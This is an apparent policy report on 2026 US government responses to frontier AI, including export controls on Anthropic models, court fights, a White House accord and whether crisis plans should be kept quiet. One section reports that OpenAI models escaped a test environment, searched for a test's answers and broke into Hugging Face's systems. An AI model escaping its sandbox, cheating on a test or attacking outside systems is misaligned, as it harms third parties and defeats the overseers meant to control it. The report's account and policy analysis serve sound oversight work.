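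Lutnick cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither clearly covers someone abroad typing a question into a chatbot. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests many members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

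Foreigners inside the United States raise a separate problem. Showing them controlled technology counts as an export to their home country, but only if the technology is released to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who receives an answer never sees the model's weights or source code, so calling this a release is "a considerable stretch." The Commerce Department might reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay counters, fairly convincingly, that export rules already exempt the machine-readable form of a program from the release rule, even though a skilled person can work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and finds the legal framework at least plausible, partly because some answers might be controlled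 information. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the department withdrew the controls a week later.

Even on the government's reading, export law could not have made Anthropic hand over its weights, remove a safeguard or stop training. Anthropic shut the models down worldwide because it couldn't separate American customers from foreign ones. A lab that checked its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans. The rule on employees might slow development more, since a lab that had to keep foreign researchers away from a model would lose some of the people working on it.

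The Defense Production Act lets the government put defense contracts ahead of a company's other work. Hegseth wanted to use it to make Anthropic give up its restrictions, according to Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). It is doubtful whether the power to prioritize contracts also lets the government demand a product the company has never sold, such as a version of Claude retrained without its limits. The act is also an awkward way to halt a training run. The president might displace the run by claiming the computing cluster for defense work, but would have to argue that the work needed the machines. A weak argument might be enough, since Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes presidents of both parties stretching the definition of national defense to subsidize favored industries.

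**Emergency economic powers.** Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used this law to restrict some cloud services to Russia. The government could use it to cut a lab off from foreign customers, but not to block purely domestic business or force a company to produce anything. An amendment exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, which considers the law an even weaker legal basis than export control.

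Through procurement exclusion, the government can refuse to buy from a company and can stop its contractors from using the company's products in government systems. This doesn't let the government order the company to change anything, but the financial pressure can be severe, and Anthropic says the designations cost it billions of dollars in business. The courts have disagreed about the limits. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation based on the narrower of the two laws, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The judge also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business at all with Anthropic (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

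On September 25, however, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a broader 2018 law. The majority held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without a bad motive, because the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to make it fail, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. If the September ruling stands, it gives the Pentagon strong leverage, mainly over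 labs that want government business.

In April 1952, with a strike about to stop steel production during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that he could not do this without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Five years earlier, Congress had considered allowing the government to seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it. In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. The Defense Production Act then included a seizure procedure, but the government's lawyers thought it was much too slow for the crisis. Congress let the procedure lapse in 1953.

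A president therefore can't take over a lab just because there is an emergency. Officials need a statute, so they are likely to stretch an existing one, as Lutnick did. The steel case also shows a risk for people who draft takeover bills. If Congress votes down a power to seize or halt AI projects, a company's lawyers can cite the vote against a president who later claims that power. A bill that stalls without a vote would help the lawyers much less.

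Courts may also be too slow to matter. The steel case moved unusually fast and still took almost two months from seizure to final ruling, while the controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks.

### What officials had ready

Lutnick used a kind of letter that his department already knew how to write, and there is little sign that anyone had adapted it for an AI model. It rested partly on a regulation about a few hostile countries but applied to every foreigner. That included Anthropic's own foreign engineers, some of whom the company presumably needed to fix the problem. Lutnick had to exempt them two weeks later. Someone who had thought through such an order in advance would probably have caught this.

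The idea of limiting access to "trusted partners" seems to have come from the executive order, which provided for such partners to get early access. The June 26 letter used the same words to describe the partners whose access to Mythos 5 it restored. On the same day, OpenAI limited its newest models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. But Anthropic had been releasing Mythos to selected partners since April, so the idea may instead have come from the company.

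Rozenshtein wanted Congress to establish the framework that was missing, with meaningful standards and a defined process. In Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Justin Hendrix pointed out that the Biden-era reporting rules, which the administration had discarded, might have alerted officials to the risk earlier. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) emphasized people and equipment. They argued that evaluation standards can't be created at the last minute, and that without them officials may have to either ban a dangerous model or accept it. They also expect executive action to come before legislation.

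On June 18, four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, what would lead him to lift the controls and who would decide. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced his shutdown bill five weeks later. The questions cover fairly well what a usable plan would have contained.

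There is no public evidence that the settlement used any outside group's text. Anthropic credits its commitments to earlier work with agencies and to its own proposals, and it was developing the standard for judging safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The reported parts of Lutnick's letters don't mention a draft from an advocacy group, though an adviser may have passed one along privately.

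As far as the record shows, Anthropic itself proposed many of the safety provisions. They deal mostly with hackers getting around safeguards on released models. The published terms don't give the government power to halt training, require an independent body to publish test results, or limit how Anthropic uses a model internally. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, speculated in Kahn's article that people worried about extinction might welcome the June order because it could slow AI down. The order kept two finished models from users for 18 days, and there is no sign that it interrupted training.

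### Preparing for a letter

A government can take control of a lab's product by letter, with no bill to which anyone could attach a provision. A fully drafted statute or an ally on a congressional committee would therefore have been of little use on June 12. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Commerce needed no formal approval from other departments, so very few people may have been able to give Lutnick a better draft.

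A template letter would be useful if it were short enough for a government lawyer to adapt in an hour. It would name the dangerous capability, exempt the staff who have to repair the safeguards, and let hospitals and power companies keep using the model for defense. It would also commit the government to giving the company the evidence within a few days, state what test would end the restriction, and expire after perhaps 30 days unless the secretary renewed it with written reasons. The lawyers in the export control bureau and the testers at CAISI would need to see it beforehand.

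Outsiders had a better chance during the negotiations, which lasted two and a half weeks. Anthropic made a proposal in the first week. Advocates could have a standard set of settlement terms ready for both sides, including outside testing, published results and rules for models that a lab uses only internally. Commerce could attach some of these terms to an export license as conditions. A company in trouble will offer the terms that burden it least, but it might accept more if its rivals had to sign the same terms. Contacts inside the labs are therefore as valuable as contacts in government.

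A few independent experts, with access agreed in advance, could also have checked the reported safeguard failure over a weekend and told officials whether Sacks's or Anthropic's account was more accurate. The open letter from cybersecurity executives shows that outsiders can organize that quickly, although its signatories were asking for the controls to end.

All such terms would be weaker than a law. The department can reopen its agreement with Anthropic at any time, and an outside group would probably lack standing to enforce the company's promises. A well-drafted letter could also make a doubtful legal power easier to use again, and the official who signs it can delete the limits before signing, as with an executive order.

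## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and what government did next

On July 16, 2026, about two weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible, and that they had escaped from a test environment and searched for the answers to the test.

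*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the think tank IAPS, describes the July 2026 incident as the first publicly confirmed case of AI models attacking an uninvolved company from start to finish on their own. Safety advocates had warned of such a failure for years, and several draft laws were already circulating. By early December the federal government had responded with an unpublished framework, a voluntary accord and a new official name for AI, but Congress had not passed a law.

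### A checklist for "February 2020"

Some groups may have had a plan when the news broke. A memo written for an event in early 2026, and posted on LessWrong after the incident, urges every AI organization to prepare for a "February 2020" moment. This is a point when AI policy is about to become the most important issue in the world, like the weeks before COVID-19 took over public life.

The memo argues that people use the word "crisis" for two modes of American security policy. In ordinary mode, there is still time to develop a proposal and build support for it. In extraordinary mode, a shock has changed what is politically acceptable and policymakers have no time to think. The memo focuses on extraordinary mode and argues that people in it fall back on what they already know. After September 11, officials turned earlier reports on intelligence reform into law, but they also picked a familiar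 enemy, Iraq. In 2008 Ben Bernanke relied on his academic work on financial panics, and in 2020 Anthony Fauci drew on three decades of experience with epidemics. All of these people were already in government, so the examples are weak evidence of how an outside group would do.

The author had asked people who expect drastic change within two or three years what they would do when it came. They typically answered that they would fly to Washington and talk to everyone they knew. The memo advises each organization to pick the one to three crises it thinks most likely, write a runbook with specific tasks for them, and update it twice a year. It also advises preparing for those tasks in advance, such as by meeting a committee's staff before needing to call them. The author expects many of the guesses about the crisis to be wrong but thinks an imperfect plan is better than none, and admits to not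 having finished one.

A group that declares an emergency too early can "poison the well" for everyone else. The memo advises readers not to worry about this much, since fear of embarrassment will probably make them start too late. That seems too relaxed, because a group that told all its contacts in July that the decisive moment had come would have to make the same calls again after something worse. A runbook could address this with a short list of tasks for a warning and a longer one for a disaster.

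### Did planning help?

The memo's author says some people found planning based on the memo very helpful in responding to the July incident. This account is secondhand, and the author doesn't name the groups or say what they did differently. No group seems to have published its runbook or described using one.

Other evidence shows that groups reacted quickly, but that doesn't necessarily mean they had planned ahead. Organizations with a press officer usually respond to big news within a day, with or without a runbook. The day after OpenAI's announcement, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quoted the head of Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for AI companies, and the US director of Control AI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of superintelligence. Two advocacy groups had endorsements ready when Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced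 their shutdown bill on July 23. The memo by Covino and colleagues includes eleven questions for OpenAI and the rest of the industry, which a congressional office could have used as written.

A statement by lab employees is better evidence of earlier work. It came out on July 28, a week after OpenAI's announcement, with more than 1,200 signatures from employees of rival companies. The organizers almost certainly started before the announcement, because a week is very little time to agree on the wording and collect that many names. But they could have started early without planning for a crisis.

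### Different lessons from one attack

Advocates wanted officials to treat the incident as a loss of control. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Fortune it should be a wake-up call, because no human was directing the models and they caused real harm. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation.

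Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim, disagreed. He said that defenders needed open models without restrictions because the safeguards on commercial American models often block legitimate security work. They do so because analyzing an attack looks much like preparing one. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that the United States should support open models good enough to compete with China's. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, thought governments were more likely to restrict open models, and said they would then owe the public more help with defense.

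People used the incident to argue for stricter safeguards, for fewer restrictions and for a policy on China. The attacker in July was the AI system itself, but a LessWrong commenter imagined a different crisis, in which people used openly available models to carry out a wave of attacks. The commenter worried that officials would then see only a security problem and lose interest in whether AI systems do what people intend.

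### The employees' statement

The employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier," asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It did not ask any company to slow down. The signers were especially concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. A company that slowed alone would risk losing ground to less careful rivals, so the labs wanted a neutral party to check that everyone was following the same rules.

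The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Decoder reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it, and found that the signers disagreed with one another in their personal comments. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

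On July 29 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by September more than 1,300 people had signed, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training, partly in response to these concerns.

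The statement's broad wording made it easier for rivals to sign but weakened it as a proposal to government. An official who agreed with it would still have had to decide which agency should build the tools and under what law. The ten principles that civil liberties groups endorsed in September 2001 had the same weakness.

### An unpublished framework and an open window

The White House was privately working on more specific measures. Trump's June executive order had given agencies until about August 1 to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on August 5 that officials and companies were developing secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Bloomberg, cited by Kahn and Forlini, had also reported in July that the White House was reviewing a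 plan for an industry standards body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had recently suggested a similar body, with membership voluntary at first.

A framework limited to models about to be released would have missed part of the July incident. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released widely on July 9 after talks with the government about its safeguards. The other was a more capable research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. Covino and colleagues therefore recommended clarifying that the framework applies as soon as a lab starts using a model internally. This recommendation is particularly useful to contingency planners because it would change an existing program and would not need a new law.

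On September 9 OpenAI publicly called for binding rules. Lehane (2026), the company's global affairs chief, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that policymakers were running out of time to set durable safeguards. He wanted Congress to pass mandatory national requirements before it adjourned, including common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. These would apply only to the few labs building the most capable systems. Until Congress acted, OpenAI would support state laws, and it endorsed four California bills that the legislature had already passed, including some it had previously declined to support.

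OpenAI acted as a policy entrepreneur, using an incident that its own models had caused to promote a blueprint for federal regulation that it had already written. Its interests partly match those of safety advocates, but it would also gain from a national framework it had helped design. Lehane said OpenAI would accept imperfect legislation if it materially raised safety standards. Advocates could reasonably use that support while pressing for stronger terms.

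By September 14, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, with OpenAI the most supportive of the companies. A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers had still not reached consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

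### The order and accord of September 29

On September 29 the heads of the largest AI companies had lunch at the White House with Trump, several cabinet members and Johnson. Trump signed two documents that day, and press coverage sometimes treated them as one.

The White House's executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Trump also asked Congress to write the term into law, which would make safety legislation harder to draft. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for example, reserves "artificial superintelligence" for extremely capable systems, while the order applies nearly the same term to any AI.

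The safety provisions are in the other document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways.
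- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The clause about entering other systems seems to reflect the summer's events, since Anthropic and Meta had by then disclosed incidents of their own.

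Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it creates no legal requirement. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the accord says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei called the accord only "a start." David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility." In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

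An outside audit is a real safety provision, and companies may find it awkward to abandon a public promise. But the accord relies on directors, who also answer to shareholders, to act on bad news. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The four layers would also offer little protection in a government takeover, because directors would be overseeing decisions the company no longer made.

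While the executives were at the White House, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, which was enough to block it.

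Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges" and wanted federal law to deal with the growing number of state AI laws. He was working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on his own bill about catastrophic risk. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for some of the largest stock offerings in history would voluntarily put safety ahead of profit.

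### A framework with secret terms

The August framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The administration denies running a licensing regime, and the June order states that its framework doesn't create one. But the government had just taken Anthropic's models offline and persuaded OpenAI to delay a release, so a lab might well treat a voluntary request as a requirement.

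A published license would at least have conditions that a company could meet and a court could review. The secret framework may contain good tests or even a way to stop a dangerous release, but advocates cannot point out its mistakes or defend a useful provision if a later administration drops it.

### Which ideas got in

The ideas that entered policy were mostly ones that companies could accept:

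| Idea | Who had proposed it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | OpenAI and others | In the accord, as a voluntary step |
| Shared industry standards | Hassabis, OpenAI | Regular meetings under the accord, but no announced standards body |
| Government testing before release | The June executive order | A voluntary framework with secret terms |
| Government oversight of internal models | Covino and colleagues | No published federal rule |
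| Mandatory incident reporting | Casar, Warner, Covino and colleagues | No federal law |
| Power to order a shutdown | Lieu and Moran, Kennedy | No law |
| An enforceable safety board | Warner and Schatz | Blocked in the Senate |
| International tools for a slowdown | Lab employees | Not in the accord |

It is hard to prove where the accord's contents came from. Outside audits and board oversight are common in banking and accounting, so officials or company lawyers could have borrowed the ideas without reading anything by an AI safety group. The companies had the best access to the administration. Altman had spoken with White House officials about slowing development, and companies had worked on the framework with the administration since at least August. The lunch guests that Roll Call named were executives and senior politicians.

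Safety groups had more access to the lab employees, reporters and sympathetic members of Congress. Encode AI and Guidelight got two of the companies in the White House talks to endorse their idea, a considerable achievement for two nonprofits, but the companies then signed an accord that left it out. As with the British railway managers before 1914, those facing government control were the ones with a say in its terms. Advocates would have needed someone in the talks to press for the provisions that were more burdensome to the companies.

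### A window for promises

The July incident seems to have opened a policy window only for voluntary commitments and private arrangements. Officials were paying attention to the problem, and there were more than enough drafts. Kingdon's politics stream was missing, because the president opposed regulation and Johnson would not commit to a bill. A single senator could also stop any attempt to pass one quickly.

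It's too early to conclude that the incident won't lead to legislation. The law on reporting cyberattacks passed fifteen months after the SolarWinds hack, and only about four and a half months have passed since Hugging Face's disclosure. A LessWrong commenter doubted that this was the great opportunity advocates had hoped for, and noted that the New Deal came more than three years after the 1929 crash. The commenter thought a real opportunity would include a government willing to mobilize on the scale of the Cold War.

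One explanation for the lack of a law is that the public barely felt the harm. Some AI security experts had said before July that it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make policymakers act. The July attack hit a company that serves mainly software developers, and the company stopped it. In 2008, calls from voters became much less hostile to the bank rescue after the stock market crashed, but nobody who blocked an AI bill in September faced similar pressure from voters. Schatz evidently didn't think a "catastrophic event" involving AI had happened yet. He told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if one happened before the election, and otherwise take up the issue afterward.

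This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Warner said every member he had talked to, in both parties, thought Congress needed to act. Cruz said he shared concerns about safety, and his objections were about which body would have authority and what would happen to state laws. A more damaging incident would make it harder to block a bill, but it would not settle those disputes. Three Mile Island is also an awkward example, because it was one of the disasters after which the average House member became less likely to vote for environmental measures. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University thought the Hugging Face attack might not lead to regulation by itself, but that it added to the alarm Anthropic's Mythos model had caused in April. If he is right, several smaller shocks could together have some of the effect of one disaster.

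Public pressure also depends on whether people hear about an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack five days before OpenAI did. Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the California, Illinois and New York laws, and no federal rule required a report. If the models had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the company might never have had to tell anyone.

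## Whether preparation can stay quiet and still work

AI companies and officials apparently worked out much of the September 2026 accord in private, and some safety advocates would like to prepare privately too. Their general strategy is already public, since The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* called in April 2026 for "prepared legislation on the shelf" and for legal authority to shut down a dangerous AI system as soon as a crisis begins. Advocates could still keep secret what their drafts say, which officials have seen them, and how they plan to use them.

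### Ten plans compared

| Plan | Who wrote it | Inside government? | Who knew beforehand | What government adopted | What happened to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's economic plan, 1973 | University economists | No | The authors and probably a few naval officers | Its main policies, mostly from 1975 | It had none that could bind the junta |
| British railway control, 1914 | Railway managers and officials | Partly | Ministers, the army and the companies | The whole plan, at once | Managers kept running the lines, but payment terms came later |
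| US industrial mobilization plan, 1939 | War Department | Yes | Anyone could buy the main text, but not the annexes | Very little at the time | Concessions to labor stayed in a secret annex |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Justice Department | Yes | Congress had already seen some of the powers | Most of the bill | Congress added a sunset clause, then made most of those powers permanent |
| Model health law, 2001 | Law professors, at a federal agency's request | No | Anyone, from the first draft | Parts of it, in more than 20 states | Critics strengthened them, but states could leave them out |
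| Treasury rescue memo, 2008 | Two Treasury officials | Yes | The Treasury and the Federal Reserve | Purchases of bank shares | Congress added oversight |
| Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2020 | Legislators, officials and outside experts | Partly | Anyone | About a third of its recommendations in full | Mandatory incident reporting became law but is not yet in force |
| Order on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Yes | No sign of a plan made for AI models | The order, then a settlement | Anthropic itself offered many of them |
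| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Two House members | Yes | Two advocacy groups, then everyone | Nothing by early December | None in force |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Probably officials and AI companies | Partly | Those in the talks | A voluntary accord | Outside audits, without legal force |

Secrecy does not explain which plans officials used. They used the Chilean plan and the Treasury memo, which were both very quiet, but also the railway plan, which the companies had helped write, and the health law, which anyone could download. The writers' position seems to matter more. When a government adopted much of a text, its writers usually worked in government, sat on an official committee or were writing at an agency's request. The Chilean economists are the main exception, and even they had a colleague in touch with the navy. An inside position was still not enough in 1939, or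 for the sponsors of the shutdown bill.

Safeguards did better when a legislature or the public saw the text before it took effect. Congress added the sunset clause in 2001 and the oversight bodies in 2008, and critics improved the health law. The table has no case in which a protection for the public began in a secret draft and became law.

Ten cases from different countries, decades and fields are weak evidence, and they probably make quiet planning look better than it is. Quiet plans that nobody used usually stay private, unlike failed bills, which remain in the congressional record. If a hundred groups had written private crisis plans and officials had used two of them, a table like this one would show two successes and no failures.

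Quiet preparation is also hard to rule out. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, said there had been "no preparatory work" behind the government's interventions of June 2026, according to PYMNTS. The Anthropic order looked improvised, which fits his claim, but a former official might not know about a draft in someone's files.

### The case for keeping quiet

Opponents can't campaign against a plan they haven't heard of. Since the Reagan administration, the Heritage Foundation has compiled a conservative agenda for the next Republican president, and it usually kept the agenda out of public view until after the election. For 2024, Heritage named it Project 2025, budgeted $22 million for it and advertised it early, according to NOTUS's *How Project 2025 Turned Into the GOP’s Biggest Political Loser*. Democrats made it a campaign issue, and in a poll Heritage commissioned,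 47 percent of respondents opposed the project and 14 percent supported it. The America First Policy Institute, run by other Trump allies, prepared its own transition plan with little marketing and attracted very little scrutiny. The comparison is useful because both groups were planning for the same candidate in the same election, though the quieter plan may also have contained less to attack.

If advocates publish a takeover plan, such as a bill for taking control of OpenAI, readers will probably assume they want a takeover, even if they hope none happens. Labs might then stop sharing information with them. A president who wanted control for military reasons could cite the plan as proof that even safety groups approved.

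Privacy also lets officials discuss options they may never support. A Commerce Department lawyer might ask an outside expert what would happen if a lab ignored an order, or whether the government could run the lab's computers without the lab's staff. If asked in public, either question could lead to news stories about the administration's intentions.

The last argument for secrecy is that Chinese leaders might see a published American takeover plan as preparation for a military race and speed up their own program. This seems the weakest argument, because foreign intelligence services might find a secret plan anyway. A secret plan would probably alarm them more than a published one that limited military use and required testing.

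### The case for circulating the text

Softening up officials requires circulating the proposal, because they can't get used to one they have never seen. The blogger gabsherm wants proposals to circulate so widely that the relevant staff remember them when the problem becomes urgent. For a quiet plan to work, the few officials who have seen it must still be in their jobs, and their colleagues must take their word for it.

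Publishing a plan also lets more readers find its mistakes. If the June order had followed a published template, an export lawyer or lab employee would very likely have noticed beforehand that it cut off Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

Other people can also promote a text once they have it. Chatham House gives the example of an American-led amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. The draft was ready years before governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. But this off-the-shelf plan was not quiet, because the United States, Canada and Mexico had been formally proposing versions to other governments since 2009. As a result, negotiators knew the text by 2016 and had already raised many of their objections.

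Secrecy can also turn possible supporters into opponents. The White House does not plan to publish its August 2026 framework for testing AI models before release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains why the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text. The group agrees that the government should rigorously test frontier models for safety and security, but objects that the executive branch is choosing which products companies may release and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress or the public.

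Axios also reported that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. Developers of open models presumably wanted to read that clause themselves but could not. The War Department had the same problem in 1939, when it hid its concessions to labor in a secret annex.

### A calculation with invented numbers

To become law, a plan has to be known to the people drafting the law, be accepted by them, and pass the vote. The percentages below for these three steps are invented, and each applies only if the plan has passed the step before it.

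| | Quiet plan | Open plan |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters know the text | 20% | 70% |
| They accept it | 60% | 30% |
| It survives the vote | 40% | 50% |
| All three | 4.8% | 10.5% |

The quiet plan is more likely to be accepted because it comes from a trusted contact and opponents have not yet attacked it. But it is less likely to win the vote because most legislators are seeing it for the first time, as they were with the Treasury's bill in 2008.

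With these numbers, the open plan is about twice as likely as the quiet plan to become law. The quiet plan becomes more likely to pass if the chance that the drafters know its text rises above about 44 percent, since 0.44 × 0.60 × 0.40 is just over the open plan's 10.5 percent. The same happens if early attacks reduce the chance that drafters accept the open plan from 30 percent to less than 14 percent.

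An executive order needs no vote, so only the first two rows apply. The quiet plan then has a 12 percent chance of working and the open plan 21 percent. The quiet plan would match the open plan if its chance of being known were only 35 percent. Quiet preparation is therefore relatively better suited to orders and letters than to laws.

The result changes most when the authors work inside government. The two Treasury officials who wrote the 2008 memo worked for the person who would use it, so the chance that he knew about it was close to 100 percent. At that value, the quiet plan's chance of becoming law rises to 24 percent. This may be why insiders' quiet plans do well in the historical cases, and it is a reason for outsiders not to copy them.

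The calculation measures only the chance of adoption. A draft prepared quietly could be adopted and still contain an error that public readers would have caught.

### How much secrecy US law allows

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires an organization to register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying and has an employee who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 percent of their working time on lobbying over three months. Time spent preparing a draft for those contacts counts as lobbying. The quarterly reports list the lobbyists, the issues and the chambers of Congress or agencies they contacted, but not individual officials or the draft itself. A group that lobbies enough to register can therefore keep its draft private, but the public will be able to see that it is lobbying.

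Tax law limits how much a charity can lobby on legislation. Many charities choose a test that lets them spend 20 percent of the first $500,000 of their annual spending on lobbying, and smaller shares above that, up to $1 million in total. Technical advice to a legislative committee counts toward the limit unless the committee itself requests it in writing. A request from one friendly member is not enough, and the advice must be available to every member, including likely opponents. The exception helps groups with drafting expertise but is of little use for quiet preparation. Executive orders and agency letters are not legislation, so a charity can draft them without using its allowance. Meetings with senior officials about those drafts may still count under the disclosure act.

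The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders for advice. According to Project On Government Oversight's November 2026 complaint, *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), such a group must have a charter, fairly balanced membership, and open meetings and records. The complaint challenges a closed Pentagon panel on future warfare whose members include Elon Musk. The act does not cover advice to Congress. It probably doesn't cover an independent group that sends an agency its own draft either, because the Supreme Court read the act narrowly in 1989. The risk of triggering the act begins when officials recruit the outsiders and give them the task.

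In March 2025, the Department of Energy secretly set up a Climate Working Group of five people known for their skepticism of climate science. The group's report went to the Environmental Protection Agency in May. Two environmental organizations sued that August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The government argued that the group was exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Judge William Young disagreed in September, and in January 2026 he entered a judgment against the department. The court found that the members had given "advice and recommendations," as quoted in *Secretive US Climate Skeptic Panel Tasked With Writing Contentious Global Warming Report*, and had not met only to exchange facts. A panel of AI experts that met with Commerce officials to write a shutdown order would probably not be exempt either.

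The judge refused to issue a preliminary injunction and considered the violation remedied once the government had released the records. These included the names of federal employees who had commented on the report, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. A lawsuit like this would be far too slow to stop an order that officials drafted over a weekend, but it could later reveal who helped write the order.

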